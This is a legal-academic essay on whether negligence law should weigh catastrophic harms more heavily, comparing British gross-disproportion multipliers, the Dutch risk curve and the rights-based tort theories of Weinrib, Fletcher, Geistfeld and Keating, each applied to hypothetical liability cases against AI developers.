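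*Edwards* favors safety in two ways. It requires a precaution unless the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and it makes the defendant prove that disproportion. In American negligence law, by contrast, the plaintiff has to prove breach.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, Britain's main safety statute, also requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is "reasonably practicable." The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, which enforces much of the Act, follows *Edwards* in reading that phrase. Its nuclear specialists start from multipliers that the agency proposed at a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station:

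- up to 3 for risks to workers;
- 2 for low risks to members of the public;
- 10 for high risks to members of the public.

HSE calls these rules of thumb. It notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to choose a figure, and it has no algorithm of its own for doing so. It does not let a company rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone, or use one to undercut established good practice.

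According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the multiplier should rise with both the size of the harm and its frequency. For a rare catastrophe, the size of the harm therefore raises the multiplier while its rarity lowers it. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone in Britain exposes each person to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, which HSE treats as broadly acceptable for an individual. A regulator who looked mainly at individual risk would give that danger a multiplier near the bottom of the scale. HSE also tells companies to consider the severity of major accidents, but its published factors do not show how much severity should add to the multiplier.

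The UK government plans to replace the gross disproportion test. In the government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a taskforce found the case law inconsistent. In older decisions, courts asked only whether the cost of a precaution was disproportionate to the risk. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a Supreme Court case about workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. The taskforce recommended a test of simple proportionality that takes account of the likelihood and scale of the harm, the number of people at risk, the cost of the precaution, and whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Nail (2025) writes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, a post on the website of the law firm Burges Salmon, that this test is substantively identical to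 one the firm had proposed.

In its March 2026 response, the UK government promised legislation to define proportionality, after consulting industry and trade unions to make sure that protection did not fall. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway.

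### The Dutch curve

HSE's multipliers depend mostly on how much risk each person faces, but a guideline the Netherlands long used for hazardous plants depended on how many people an accident could kill at once. The yearly chance of an accident killing N or more people was not supposed to exceed 0.001 divided by N squared. An accident ten times as deadly therefore had to be a hundred times less likely, whereas a rule based only on expected deaths would require it to be ten times less likely.

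| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable yearly chance | Implied weight on each death, compared with an accident that kills ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 100 |
| 10 million (extrapolated) | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 1 million |

Dutch planners used the guideline to decide what could be built near a chemical plant, and it was not designed for pandemics. The last row shows that a court applying the same principle to a pandemic would require a developer to demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 100 quadrillion, which no developer could do. A multiplier that keeps growing with the death toll also makes fanaticism worse. With a weight of a million on each death, a $150 million precaution against a pandemic that kills ten million people would break even at a risk reduction of about one in a trillion. The expert in the courtroom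 version of Pascal's mugging offered that figure with nothing to support it.

The British and Dutch approaches produce multipliers of 10 and a million for the same pandemic, and neither includes a reason for stopping where it does. A court using a fixed multiplier would also need a rule for when it applies. Suppose the court applied a multiplier of 10 to any accident that killed more than 50 people, roughly the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. At $14.2 million per death, a precaution that removed a 1% chance of 50 deaths would be worth $7.1 million. If the accident would kill 51 people, the same precaution would be worth $72 million. A sliding scale would avoid the jump, but someone would still have to choose how steeply it rises.

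### Extra care in American law

American courts already require more than ordinary care from some defendants. Common carriers, such as railroads and bus lines, traditionally owe their passengers the highest degree of care consistent with running the service. Pandya notes that courts have read these standards to require some precautions that cost more than the harm they would be expected to prevent, so the Hand approach typically does not apply. Legislatures sometimes extend the standard, as Connecticut has done for school buses.

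The carrier's duty is a poor model for catastrophes because it depends on the relationship with the passenger. A railroad owes extra care to a single rider but only ordinary care to a town beside the track, even if a derailed tank car could kill hundreds of people there. New York's highest court abandoned the special standard in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998), reasoning that the ordinary standard already requires more care when the danger is greater.

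The rules for electricity come closer to giving severe harm extra weight. Pennsylvania's courts expect power companies to use the highest degree of care practicable because high-voltage current is so dangerous. Congress has gone further for workplaces. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the most protective feasible limit on toxic substances, and that the agency need not show that the benefits exceed the costs.

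The plain Hand formula already requires care in proportion to the risk, and a multiplier would require more than that. A plaintiff might cite the call for proportional care in the findings of California's SB 53 as support for a multiplier, but that call fits the plain formula better.

### Risk aversion

The most familiar argument for extra weight is that each dollar matters more to people who have fewer dollars left. In the standard model behind Weitzman's dismal theorem, losing a fraction f of one's consumption does 1/(1 − f) times as much harm as a simple dollar count would indicate. The multiplier is 2 for someone who loses half and 10 for someone who loses 90%.

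If everyone in the United States shared a $200 billion loss, it would take about 0.7% of a year's output, and the multiplier would be 1.007. Sharing the loss would be difficult in practice, because a developer with $5 billion could compensate victims for only 2.5% of it. If the loss ruined the people it fell on, a multiplier of 2 or more would be reasonable. That higher multiplier depends on how the loss is distributed, so a $200 million flood that ruins a single town deserves the same multiplier per victim.

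Giving deaths extra weight counts their severity twice, because the value of a statistical life already reflects how much people dread a small chance of dying. Applying a multiplier of 10 means valuing each life at $142 million, ten times what the evidence suggests people would pay for their own safety. A company with a fixed safety budget would then prevent one expected death in a catastrophe with money that could have prevented ten in ordinary accidents.

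The value of a statistical life leaves out the damage that mass death does to survivors. A court should add that damage to L, where an expert can estimate it and the other side can challenge the estimate. Including it in k instead would make it impossible to check.

People may also simply care more about many deaths at once than about the same number of separate deaths. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes tested this in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995) by surveying people about accidents on the London Underground. Respondents were willing to pay about 50% more to prevent a death on the Underground than one on the road, but mainly because passengers have so little control. They placed almost no extra value on preventing deaths in large accidents. Those accidents would have killed dozens of people, so this result is only weak evidence about how people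 value preventing millions of deaths.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper published the same year, analyzed choices that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. A planner who builds now loses the chance to decide later with better information, so waiting has an extra value, which economists call option value. A comparison that treats today as the only chance to decide leaves this value out.

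This matters for AI because a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot take them back. Suppose publishing the weights would be worth $300 million, and there is a 0.1% chance that the model would enable a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $200 million, so publishing is reasonable if the only alternative is never to publish. But suppose the company could wait six months, losing $50 million in benefits, and run tests that would reveal whether the model was dangerous. Waiting would then prevent $200 million of expected harm for $50 million.

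The Hand formula gives the right answer here without a multiplier if the plaintiff names the right untaken precaution, which is six months of testing before publication. A court that considered only a permanent ban would wrongly excuse the company. Multiplying the harm by 10 to correct for irreversibility would wrongly lead a court to impose the ban.

The argument also depends on learning something during the delay. If the tests would catch a dangerous model only a quarter of the time, waiting would just break even, and if they would reveal nothing, it would be a pure loss. Delay can also close off options permanently, for example when a patient dies while a company tests a model that might have sped up her treatment.

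### Risks that estimates miss

Experts and companies sometimes badly underestimate rare disasters. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had said about 1 in 100. The program eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake. If it does, the true risk might be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility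 of a mistake.

That is a strong reason to distrust a developer's one-in-a-billion estimate, but it doesn't support a multiplier of 3 or 10. The estimate in this example had to be multiplied by 1,000, while a risk that engineers have measured well would need almost no correction. A court should correct P itself, and should avoid correcting it twice, because an expert may already have allowed for mistakes. If an expert triples the probability to be cautious and uses the Department of Health and Human Services' high value for a life, and the court then applies a multiplier of 10, the precaution's estimated value will be about 45 times the original.

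Someone who underestimates a danger does not necessarily underestimate how much a precaution would reduce it. NASA's managers underestimated the shuttle's total risk and were also overconfident in its safety features. A developer that underestimates its model's risk may likewise overestimate how well its filter works. Multiplying the filter's expected benefit to give severe harm extra weight would then make the error larger.

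Ambiguity aversion has a similar weakness as a reason for using a fixed multiplier. Franzoni found that it supports some precautions and counts against others, so a single value of k would undervalue an informative test and overvalue an unproven safeguard.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

A more radical proposal is to set probabilities aside when nobody knows them and follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought the rule made sense only when the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum the rule guarantees, and could face intolerable outcomes under the other options.

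Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once oversaw federal regulation at the White House, applied the maximin rule to policy in *Maximin* (2020). He considers it a terrible idea in general, because it ignores how unlikely the worst case may be and how much it costs to avoid. He thinks it may be justified under deep uncertainty, when regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, and perhaps when the distribution of losses has a fat tail. The rule may also lead to the same choice as cost-benefit analysis when the worst case is either fairly likely or bad enough to dominate the expected value, and in those cases the Hand formula is sufficient.

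The remaining case, deep uncertainty, is the one that matters for AI. Sunstein's main reservation about using maximin there is that a new technology may have a small or unknown chance of enormous benefits, which he calls miracles and treats as the counterpart of worst cases. If AI might cure most cancers, Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little about gains is plainly false. Maximin would also forbid only some developments. A cheap safeguard that preserves the benefits satisfies Rawls's conditions much better than a ban on a new model does, and a plaintiff who argues for the safeguard seldom needs maximin to win.

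The precautionary principle is a looser way of giving extra weight to severe harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That fits the Hand formula well, since a court can find a precaution cost-justified without being certain of P. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong principle forbids every option, including regulation, because each carries some risk.

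### When the precaution costs lives

Sunstein's objection also applies to a multiplier that gives extra weight to the risks a precaution removes but not to those it creates. For example, in 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it.

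The UK government review makes a similar complaint about nuclear power. It estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, which also harms health. Safety regulators cannot count that benefit in individual decisions, so costly safety demands can delay cleaner power without anyone weighing the harm of the delay. The review also describes inspectors who challenged the spent-fuel pool in a Japanese-American reactor design. One alternative needed a ramp 230 meters long, and some would have increased risk. The regulator eventually accepted the original design. But the review calls the alternatives grossly disproportionate, so the company could have refused them under the existing test. The episode is better evidence of cautious inspectors and compliant companies than of a flaw in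 the multiplier.

Suppose a precaution delays an AI model that would speed up medical research, and the delay causes 50 deaths. The precaution also removes a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people, which prevents 10 expected deaths. Under the plain formula, the precaution costs $710 million and is worth $142 million, so the developer may skip it. With a multiplier of 10 on the pandemic alone, the precaution is worth $1.42 billion, and the developer would be negligent for skipping it, even though it causes 50 deaths and prevents an expected 10.

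A court could prevent this by subtracting the deaths a precaution causes from the deaths it prevents before applying the multiplier. The multiplier would then require developers to spend more money on safety, but never to take a precaution that causes more deaths than it prevents. Both numbers would be hard to prove, because a developer can always claim that its model would have cured a disease, and that claim is as speculative as a plaintiff's account of a pandemic. A court should demand the same kind of evidence for both.

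### Whether an American court could adopt a multiplier

A state supreme court could probably give severe harm extra weight without a statute, because judges made most of negligence law, including much of the duty of common carriers, and the Restatement (Third) leaves them room to do so. Jurors have even more freedom. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they only have to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. A juror who thinks that such a person would spend $300 million to avert $100 million of expected harm from mass death can vote that way without explaining why.

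California also has an instruction for inherently dangerous activities, which tells jurors that failing to use extreme caution is negligence. A judge who gave it in a suit over an AI catastrophe would in effect adopt a multiplier without specifying its size. The developer would reply that the instruction suits electricity and explosives, which are dangerous to anyone who touches them, while most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless. The case for giving the instruction would be stronger if the developer knew the model could help design a pathogen.

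Courts are much less likely to adopt a numerical multiplier. No witness could testify that it should be 3 rather than 4, and a court that chose a figure would be making the kind of policy judgment that judges usually leave to legislatures. A federal court hearing a claim under state law would have to follow the state's rule and could not invent its own.

Courts may also respond to the scale of a harm by requiring less of defendants. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to keep workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families, partly because the resulting liability could have burdened the whole community. Ramakrishnan cites the decision as an example of judges limiting negligence liability that would suppress valuable activity, and suggests that they may need to screen many claims against AI developers closely. The concern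 about suppressing valuable activity would also weigh against a multiplier.

A court could come closer to *Edwards* by shifting the burden of proof to the developer. In a stronger version of the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan proposes, a judge would tell jurors to find for the plaintiff unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care. When nobody can estimate P well, that change would matter more than a multiplier of 3, because the party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It would also give developers a reason to test their models. But it would apply only after a model had clearly misbehaved, and it would not help plaintiffs much if someone had deliberately misused a model that worked as designed.

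Even a well-chosen multiplier could backfire against a developer that cannot pay for the catastrophe, because such a developer can give up on meeting a stricter standard. In the version of Ramakrishnan's example where the last safety step costs $1 billion, the plain formula would require only the advanced regime, and the developer would buy it. A multiplier of 3 would require the comprehensive regime, which the developer would not buy to protect $5 billion in assets. It would fall back on the basic regime, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.5% to 1%.

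A regulator that can act before an accident avoids this problem. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, considers shutting down a facility that fails to meet its basic safety levels, however much the operator could pay in damages.

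## Rights-based duties to take more care than costs justify

A disproportion multiplier still lets a defendant trade other people's safety for money, though on less favorable terms. Some legal philosophers hold that a person's claim to physical security matters more than someone else's profit or convenience, so reasonable care can require a precaution that costs more than the expected harm it prevents. Geistfeld (2001), in *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle That Safety Matters More Than Money*, calls this the safety principle and tries to fit it into cost-benefit analysis. Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, argues that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong method when a risk threatens death or devastating injury.

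A 1999 verdict that Geistfeld discusses suggests that many jurors feel the same way. The jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion, partly out of anger at a 1973 company memo that put the cost of deaths in fuel fires at $2.40 per car. That figure was based on about 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each. One juror said that people were "just like numbers" to the company. A judge later cut the award to $1.2 billion. But nobody wants to spend everything on safety, as Geistfeld notes, so a theory has to specify how much extra care a defendant owes.

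### Who endangers whom

The Hand formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, but Wright argues that ordinary morality takes this into account. People generally think it unjust to expose others to a substantial risk they have not accepted merely for one's own benefit, even if the expected gain exceeds the others' expected loss. They also think that a bystander need not take on a significant burden to rescue a stranger, even when the attempt would do more good than harm. Unless the attempt was foolhardy, they consider a rescuer heroic, not careless, even if the danger to her was greater than her chance of success.

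To test these theories, suppose an AI model helps run a chemical plant beside a city of a million people and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident that kills everyone there. A $25 million safeguard would remove the risk. On average it would prevent one death, worth $14.2 million at the official value, so the developer may skip it under the Hand formula.

Each resident faces a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the danger were instead a pathogen that could kill any million of the 340 million people in the United States, each person's risk would be only 1 in 340 million. The Hand formula treats the two cases alike, but several rights-based theories may not.

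### Whether negligence law uses the formula

Wright and Zipursky, in *Sleight of hand*, deny that the Hand formula describes negligence law. By Wright's count, between 1947 and July 2002 the Supreme Court cited *Carroll Towing* once, in passing, state courts cited it 49 times, and federal appeals courts cited it 57 times. Of the appeals court citations, 25 came from the Seventh Circuit after Richard Posner became a judge there. Outside the Seventh Circuit, the formula is mentioned more than rarely only by courts in Louisiana, where the state supreme court excused the power company in the radio antenna case.

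Posner's main claim is that judges were weighing costs against risks long before Hand wrote the formula down, and those counts do not refute it. Wright replies that such weighing almost never explains the results of cases, but the same opinion can often support either reading. In *Nussbaum v. Lacopo*, which Weil discusses, a golf ball flew off a course and hit the plaintiff. The court said that even the best golfers sometimes hook or slice, and emphasized that this accident was very unlikely. William Landes and Posner read the decision as a comparison of a high burden with a low probability. A critic could say that the court simply thought the risk too small to matter.

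Zipursky focuses on the meaning of "negligence". He relies partly on jury instructions, which refer to ordinary care and reasonable prudence. Many defendants are also negligent through inadvertence. A driver who fails to notice a red light has not decided that looking isn't worth the effort. The law also recognizes several levels of care, which makes little sense if ordinary care already means taking every precaution worth its cost.

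Zipursky accepts that a higher cost usually counts against a precaution and a larger reduction in risk counts in its favor. His argument therefore leaves a jury free to depart from the formula but offers no guidance on when it should. It also has less force against a developer that considered the $25 million safeguard and rejected it because of the price, since that decision was deliberate. A juror applying the ordinary care standard could reasonably vote either way.

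### Weinrib, Wright and substantial risks

Ernest Weinrib, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, offers a more definite standard in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995). He bases tort law on corrective justice, the idea that a court should undo a wrong that one person has done to another. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A tort suit concerns only the relationship between the defendant and the plaintiff, so a benefit to other people cannot justify wronging the plaintiff.
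2. Both parties are free and equal. If the plaintiff's security depended on how much it would cost the defendant to respect it, the parties would not be equal.
3. Every action creates some risk, so a duty to avoid all risk would leave the defendant no freedom to act.

It follows that a defendant has to avoid a real risk whatever the cost, but may ignore one too slight to distinguish from the ordinary risks of doing anything. Lord Reid took a similar view in *Bolton v Stone*, a case about a cricket ball. Weil recounts that he refused to consider how difficult precautions would be. If cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, Lord Reid said, "it should not be played there at all."

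This standard can protect individuals more strongly than the Hand formula, but it can also protect them much less when a huge loss would fall on many people who each face only a tiny risk. Each resident of the city can complain only about her own one-in-a-million risk, not about the danger to the other 999,999 people. If a one-in-a-million risk is too slight to count, the developer could leave it in place even if the safeguard cost only $1,000.

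Weinrib could reply that a one-in-a-million risk of death is still a real risk. Lord Reid wanted courts to consider how serious the consequences would be, but he meant the consequences for a person struck by a ball. His remark is therefore more useful for distinguishing a death from a bruise than for distinguishing a million deaths from one. If the risk does count, Weinrib's theory requires the developer to remove it even at a cost of billions.

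Wright offers a possible way out in his account of the first Restatement of Torts (1934). Its text says that a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act. Wright thinks its drafters had something stricter in mind, and meant only to excuse defendants for the inherent risks of valuable activities when those risks were:

- not too serious;
- necessary for a benefit wanted by the people at risk or by everyone;
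- as low as was feasible without significantly impairing that benefit;
- significantly outweighed by the benefit.

The developer fails the third condition if the safeguard would leave the model just as useful. But Wright later found three levels of risk in the English cases, and under that account a defendant may leave a small risk in place if it has a valid reason. An expense of $25 million would probably be a valid reason. The two accounts lead to different results, and the stricter one depends on Wright's interpretation of what the drafters intended.

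### Fletcher's reciprocity of risk

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), George Fletcher argues that a victim may recover for an injury if the defendant exposed her to a danger much greater than, or different in kind from, any she posed in return. A pilot whose plane falls on a house must pay for the damage even without proof that he was careless, because the people in the house posed no similar danger to him. Two pilots whose planes collide in midair endangered each other about equally, so neither can recover without showing that the other was careless.

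The developer's risk is not reciprocal. Keating cites a rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States, so someone who drives 10,000 miles a year creates about a 1 in 6,700 chance of a death each year. The developer creates a risk of one expected death, which is thousands of times greater. The risk is still not reciprocal if it is spread over the whole country, because drivers also spread their risks widely. Fletcher's theory therefore seems to give victims a claim even if Weinrib's does not.

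The developer could respond that it adds less than 1% to the risk a resident accepts from traffic, since an American driver has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of dying on the road each year. But that is the combined risk from everyone's driving, and much of it comes from people who also bear it. The developer is one company endangering people who pose no comparable danger to it.

A bigger difficulty is that Fletcher's theory is mainly about who should pay for an accident, not which precautions someone should have taken. If the developer had $5 billion and paid out all of it after killing a million people, the victims' families would receive $5,000 for each death. A right to compensation is worth little in a catastrophe unless it makes the developer more careful beforehand.

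### Geistfeld's extra weight for fatal risks

Geistfeld reaches a different rule by following the economic argument for the Hand formula until it breaks down.

1. The people at risk have not agreed to the danger and do not directly benefit from it, and they own their bodies. The law should therefore start by protecting them, and a developer needs, in effect, to buy their permission.
2. The price of permission is the smallest sum they would accept for bearing the risk. If a precaution costs less than that, both sides would prefer the precaution. If it costs more, both would prefer the payment. When the sum equals P times L, this bargain gives the same answer as the Hand formula.
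3. For many injuries, damages can replace the payment. Someone who would accept $5 to face a 1 in 10,000 risk should receive $50,000 if a careless defendant injures her. Over 10,000 exposures, that is worth the same as $5 each time.
4. Damages cannot do this for someone who dies, and wrongful-death awards mostly do not try.

Victims of careless, fatal risks therefore never receive the full payment due under the imaginary bargain. Giving safety and money equal weight might be fair when compensation is complete, but it favors defendants when compensation is missing. Geistfeld would correct this by giving safety more weight in the standard of care. To illustrate, he doubles the value of safety, so that a defendant must take a precaution that costs less than twice what the people at risk would accept as payment for bearing the risk.

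If the official value of a life is a fair guide to that sum, the million residents would accept $14.2 million in total. Twice that is $28.4 million, so the developer would have to buy the $25 million safeguard. The argument seems especially strong for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt developer could not fully compensate the injured survivors either.

But Geistfeld lists three settings in which ordinary cost-benefit analysis can be fair: risks to numerous potential victims, reciprocal risks, and contracts in which the risk falls on buyers. A threat to a million people seems to fall in the first group, in which case the developer could skip the safeguard. He also thinks that, for practical reasons, the law can rarely depart far from the results of cost-benefit analysis. His rule works much like a disproportion multiplier of 2, though he gives a better explanation of why fatal risks deserve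 a multiplier.

### Keating on precautions that are merely feasible

Keating adapts an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Transmitting equipment has crushed a television technician during a broadcast of *Baywatch* to a billion viewers, and the only way to save her life is to interrupt the show for thirty minutes. If each viewer would pay two cents to avoid the interruption, their total loss is $20 million, more than the official value of her life. Keating argues that no number of disappointed viewers could justify letting her die, because missing a television show is not comparable to death.

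Keating considers harms comparable when they disrupt people's lives to a similar degree. Death is comparable to permanent paralysis but not to inconvenience, so someone forced to choose between death and paralysis should consider how many people each would affect. If an injury can be repaired, a court can make the outcome fair afterward by making the defendant pay. If it can't be repaired, the precautions taken beforehand have to be fair, and it is unfair to impose a significant risk of death or devastating injury on some people to spare others a much less serious burden.

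He finds this idea in two federal standards that are stricter than the Hand formula:

- **Safety:** the defendant must eliminate every significant risk, whatever the cost. This suits activities that society could restrict without grave loss, such as using pesticides when food is abundant.
- **Feasibility:** the defendant must eliminate every significant risk that it can eliminate without crippling the activity. This suits activities that people depend on, such as refining petroleum.

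Under either standard, a developer with $5 billion could not refuse a $25 million safeguard just because it prevents only $14.2 million of expected harm. If the risk is significant and the safeguard is feasible, skipping it is unfair to the residents.

It is less certain whether the risk is significant. Keating gives a lifetime cancer risk of less than one in a million as an example of an insignificant risk, and the residents' risk is right at that threshold. If the danger recurred every year for 80 years, each resident would face a risk of about 1 in 12,500, well above the threshold. Over the same 80 years, the risk from a pathogen that might strike any American would be only about 1 in 4 million.

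But Keating does not think significance is mainly a matter of probability. It also depends on how grave the harm is and how much the risk stands out from the others that come with an activity. He considers a gas-tank explosion a more significant risk in a family car than on a motorcycle, even if equally likely, because families do not expect it and it is easier to avoid in a car. The death of a whole city because a software company skipped an affordable safeguard seems grave and unnecessary, so Keating would probably condemn the developer in both versions of the case.

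His own examples make that conclusion less secure, because the standards he defends apply to activities so large that some people are certain to be hurt. An estimated 35,000 American cotton workers, for example, had the most disabling stage of brown lung disease. The technician will certainly die if the broadcast continues. The accident in the city, however, will almost certainly never happen, so a developer could say it is not sacrificing anyone.

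The price of the safeguard affects each theory differently. The table shows whether the developer must buy it.

| Standard | $10 million | $25 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | Yes | No | No |
| Geistfeld, with safety counted twice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keating, if the risk is significant | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the activity would survive |
| Weinrib, if the risk is real | Yes | Yes | Yes |
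| Weinrib, if the risk is too slight | No | No | No |

### Whether the people at risk would rather have the money

The most direct objection to these stricter standards is that they can make everyone worse off, as Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued against Keating's earlier work. The $25 million safeguard costs $25 per resident, but at the official value of a life, each resident would pay only $14.20 to remove the risk. If the developer skipped the safeguard and gave each resident $20, the residents would be better off and the developer would save $5 million. A rule that requires the safeguard prevents this trade, which both sides might prefer.

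The weakness in this objection is that nobody is offering the residents $20. If the developer skips the safeguard, it keeps the whole $25 million and leaves the residents with the risk. The Hand formula permits this because it requires only that the developer *could* have compensated them. Geistfeld notes that the usual defense of cost-benefit analysis relies on taxes and public spending to share out the gains, so that defense is weaker when nobody shares them. The objection would be much stronger if the developer actually paid the residents and obtained their informed consent.

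Scholars also disagree about who decides how much safety is worth. Keating relies on a ranking of human interests that people with different values could accept, with life and health above lesser goods, rather than on what people would pay. Slavny (2024), in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, has reservations about this objective approach. Some residents might prefer the cheaper service, or the jobs it brings, to a tiny reduction in risk. The approach is easier to defend for strangers whom the developer cannot consult, and strangers are most of the potential victims of a catastrophe.

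A related objection is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. The $1 billion spent to prevent one expected death could prevent about 70 deaths at $14.2 million each. Keating replies that there is almost always a more efficient way to save lives, so a society that always waited for it would keep refusing to save the people in front of it. This answers the claim that money must always go where it saves the most lives, but a difference of 70 to 1 is still a strong reason to spend the money elsewhere if anyone would actually do so. A company that wins its lawsuit is more likely to pay the money to its shareholders.

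### Aggregation

Keating refuses to add up small burdens across people, and critics can ask why deaths should be added up. If the developer spread the cost of the safeguard over 500 million users, each would pay five cents. Keating would say that no number of five-cent losses can outweigh a death. But if losses can't be added across people, neither can the million deaths, and the residents' case would rest on one person's one-in-a-million risk.

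He answers that comparable harms do add up. A million deaths are worse than one, but a billion disappointments do not amount to a death. He also allows benefits to accumulate within one person's life. A single trip to the grocery store isn't worth much, but giving up every trip would severely restrict a person's life, and that loss is serious enough to compare with the risk of a fatal crash.

This preserves the judgment that a million deaths are very bad, but it leaves open how to discount them for probability. Five cents is trivial next to a death, but a one-in-a-million risk of death may be trivial too. Most people accept risks of that size for small conveniences, such as driving to rent a video, one of Keating's examples. Keating replies that courts should judge whole practices rather than single acts, and that drivers share both the benefits and the dangers of driving. The residents get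 less from the model than drivers get from the roads. If they all used it daily and depended on it, the two cases would look much more alike.

### Paralysis

A duty to remove every risk of death would forbid nearly everything, including driving, selling medicine and releasing software. Weinrib's third premise and Keating's requirement that a risk be significant are both meant to prevent this. Keating reasons that people need both security and the freedom to act, so a rule that destroyed one to protect the other would defeat its own purpose. *Between absolutism and efficiency* (Keating 2019) replies to critics, including Geistfeld, that his standards are a rational alternative to cost-benefit analysis. They allow trade-offs, but only between things of comparable importance.

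The significance requirement brings back some of the problems of a de minimis threshold, since lawyers will disagree about how to describe the risk. His focus on practices helps with some of these disputes. A court should not judge one of a model's billion daily conversations in isolation, any more than it should judge a single car trip that way. But he concedes that practices are poorly defined and that common-law courts, which decide one case at a time, are less able than a regulator to consider a practice as a whole. A court might treat the relevant practice as one model, one company's models or the whole industry, and the risk would look very different under each definition.

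Suppose the developer's model creates 1,000 separate dangers like the one to the city, and removing each one would take its own $25 million safeguard. Removing them all would cost $25 billion, five times what the developer has. Keating says that when a court cannot distinguish between many small risks, the cost of removing one is really the cost of removing them all, and if that is too high, it is rational to remove none. By this reasoning, the developer could leave in place about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths. A court could more sensibly ask it to remove as many dangers as it could afford, but Keating's argument gives no way to choose which ones.

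### Lives on both sides

AI systems may also save lives, and then a rule that puts safety ahead of money cannot settle the case. Suppose that installing the safeguard would prevent one expected death but cause three deaths by delaying a medical use of the model. Keating discusses a similar choice about a polio vaccine that prevents many cases but gives the disease to a few people. He readily approves the vaccine because the harms on both sides are the same and it lowers everyone's chance of getting polio. By this reasoning, the developer should release the model without delay.

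The comparison works only if the same people face the danger and receive the benefit. Everyone who takes the vaccine was already at risk of polio, but the people living beside the chemical plant may not be the patients who need the medical model, so releasing it could raise the residents' risk to lower the patients' risk. If both groups are random members of the public, the release lowers each person's overall chance of dying, and the vaccine case is a good guide. If a poor city bears the danger and patients elsewhere get the treatment, counting deaths alone would miss the unfairness that worries Keating. He explicitly does not address the more complicated cases in which a precaution against one risk increases another.

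Weinrib's theory handles this situation worse. If benefits to outsiders cannot justify wronging the plaintiff, a court would have to ignore the three patients once it decided that the residents' risk was real. Ramakrishnan argues that even someone who thinks only about rights can object to this. If liability keeps useful defensive tools from the public, such as software that finds security flaws before attackers do, it harms people who are not in court and whose safety matters as much as the plaintiff's.

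### When the stakes are gigantic

Ramakrishnan believes that justice between the parties is at the core of tort law. But he thinks it plausible that, for "truly gigantic" risks such as a biological catastrophe, the importance of preventing harm and providing benefits overall far outweighs it. He has two other reasons to focus on those effects: tort law and ordinary morality conflict on when fairness requires proof of fault, and a liability rule can itself wrong third parties.

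His view does not always favor potential victims. In the case of the city, the loss would be enormous but is so unlikely that the total expected harm is one death. A court that looked only at that total would excuse the developer that skipped the $25 million safeguard. A defender of rights could say that this is when people need protection from a decision based only on the total.

The argument from scale is more convincing when the expected harm is also large. If the chance of the accident were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $14.2 billion. Suppose the only safeguard cost $10 billion and would put the whole industry out of business. The Hand formula would require it. Keating's feasibility standard, which usually requires more care than the Hand formula, would not, because it protects activities that flourish in the market. His safety standard would require the safeguard if society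 could do without the industry.

Ramakrishnan also thinks it may be wrong to make someone with a strong claim spend more on her lawsuit for other people's benefit. This is one of his reasons for letting plaintiffs rely on a model's malfunction as evidence of carelessness. Some scholars would instead make plaintiffs prove exactly what a company did wrong, because the plaintiffs' investigations expose dangerous practices.

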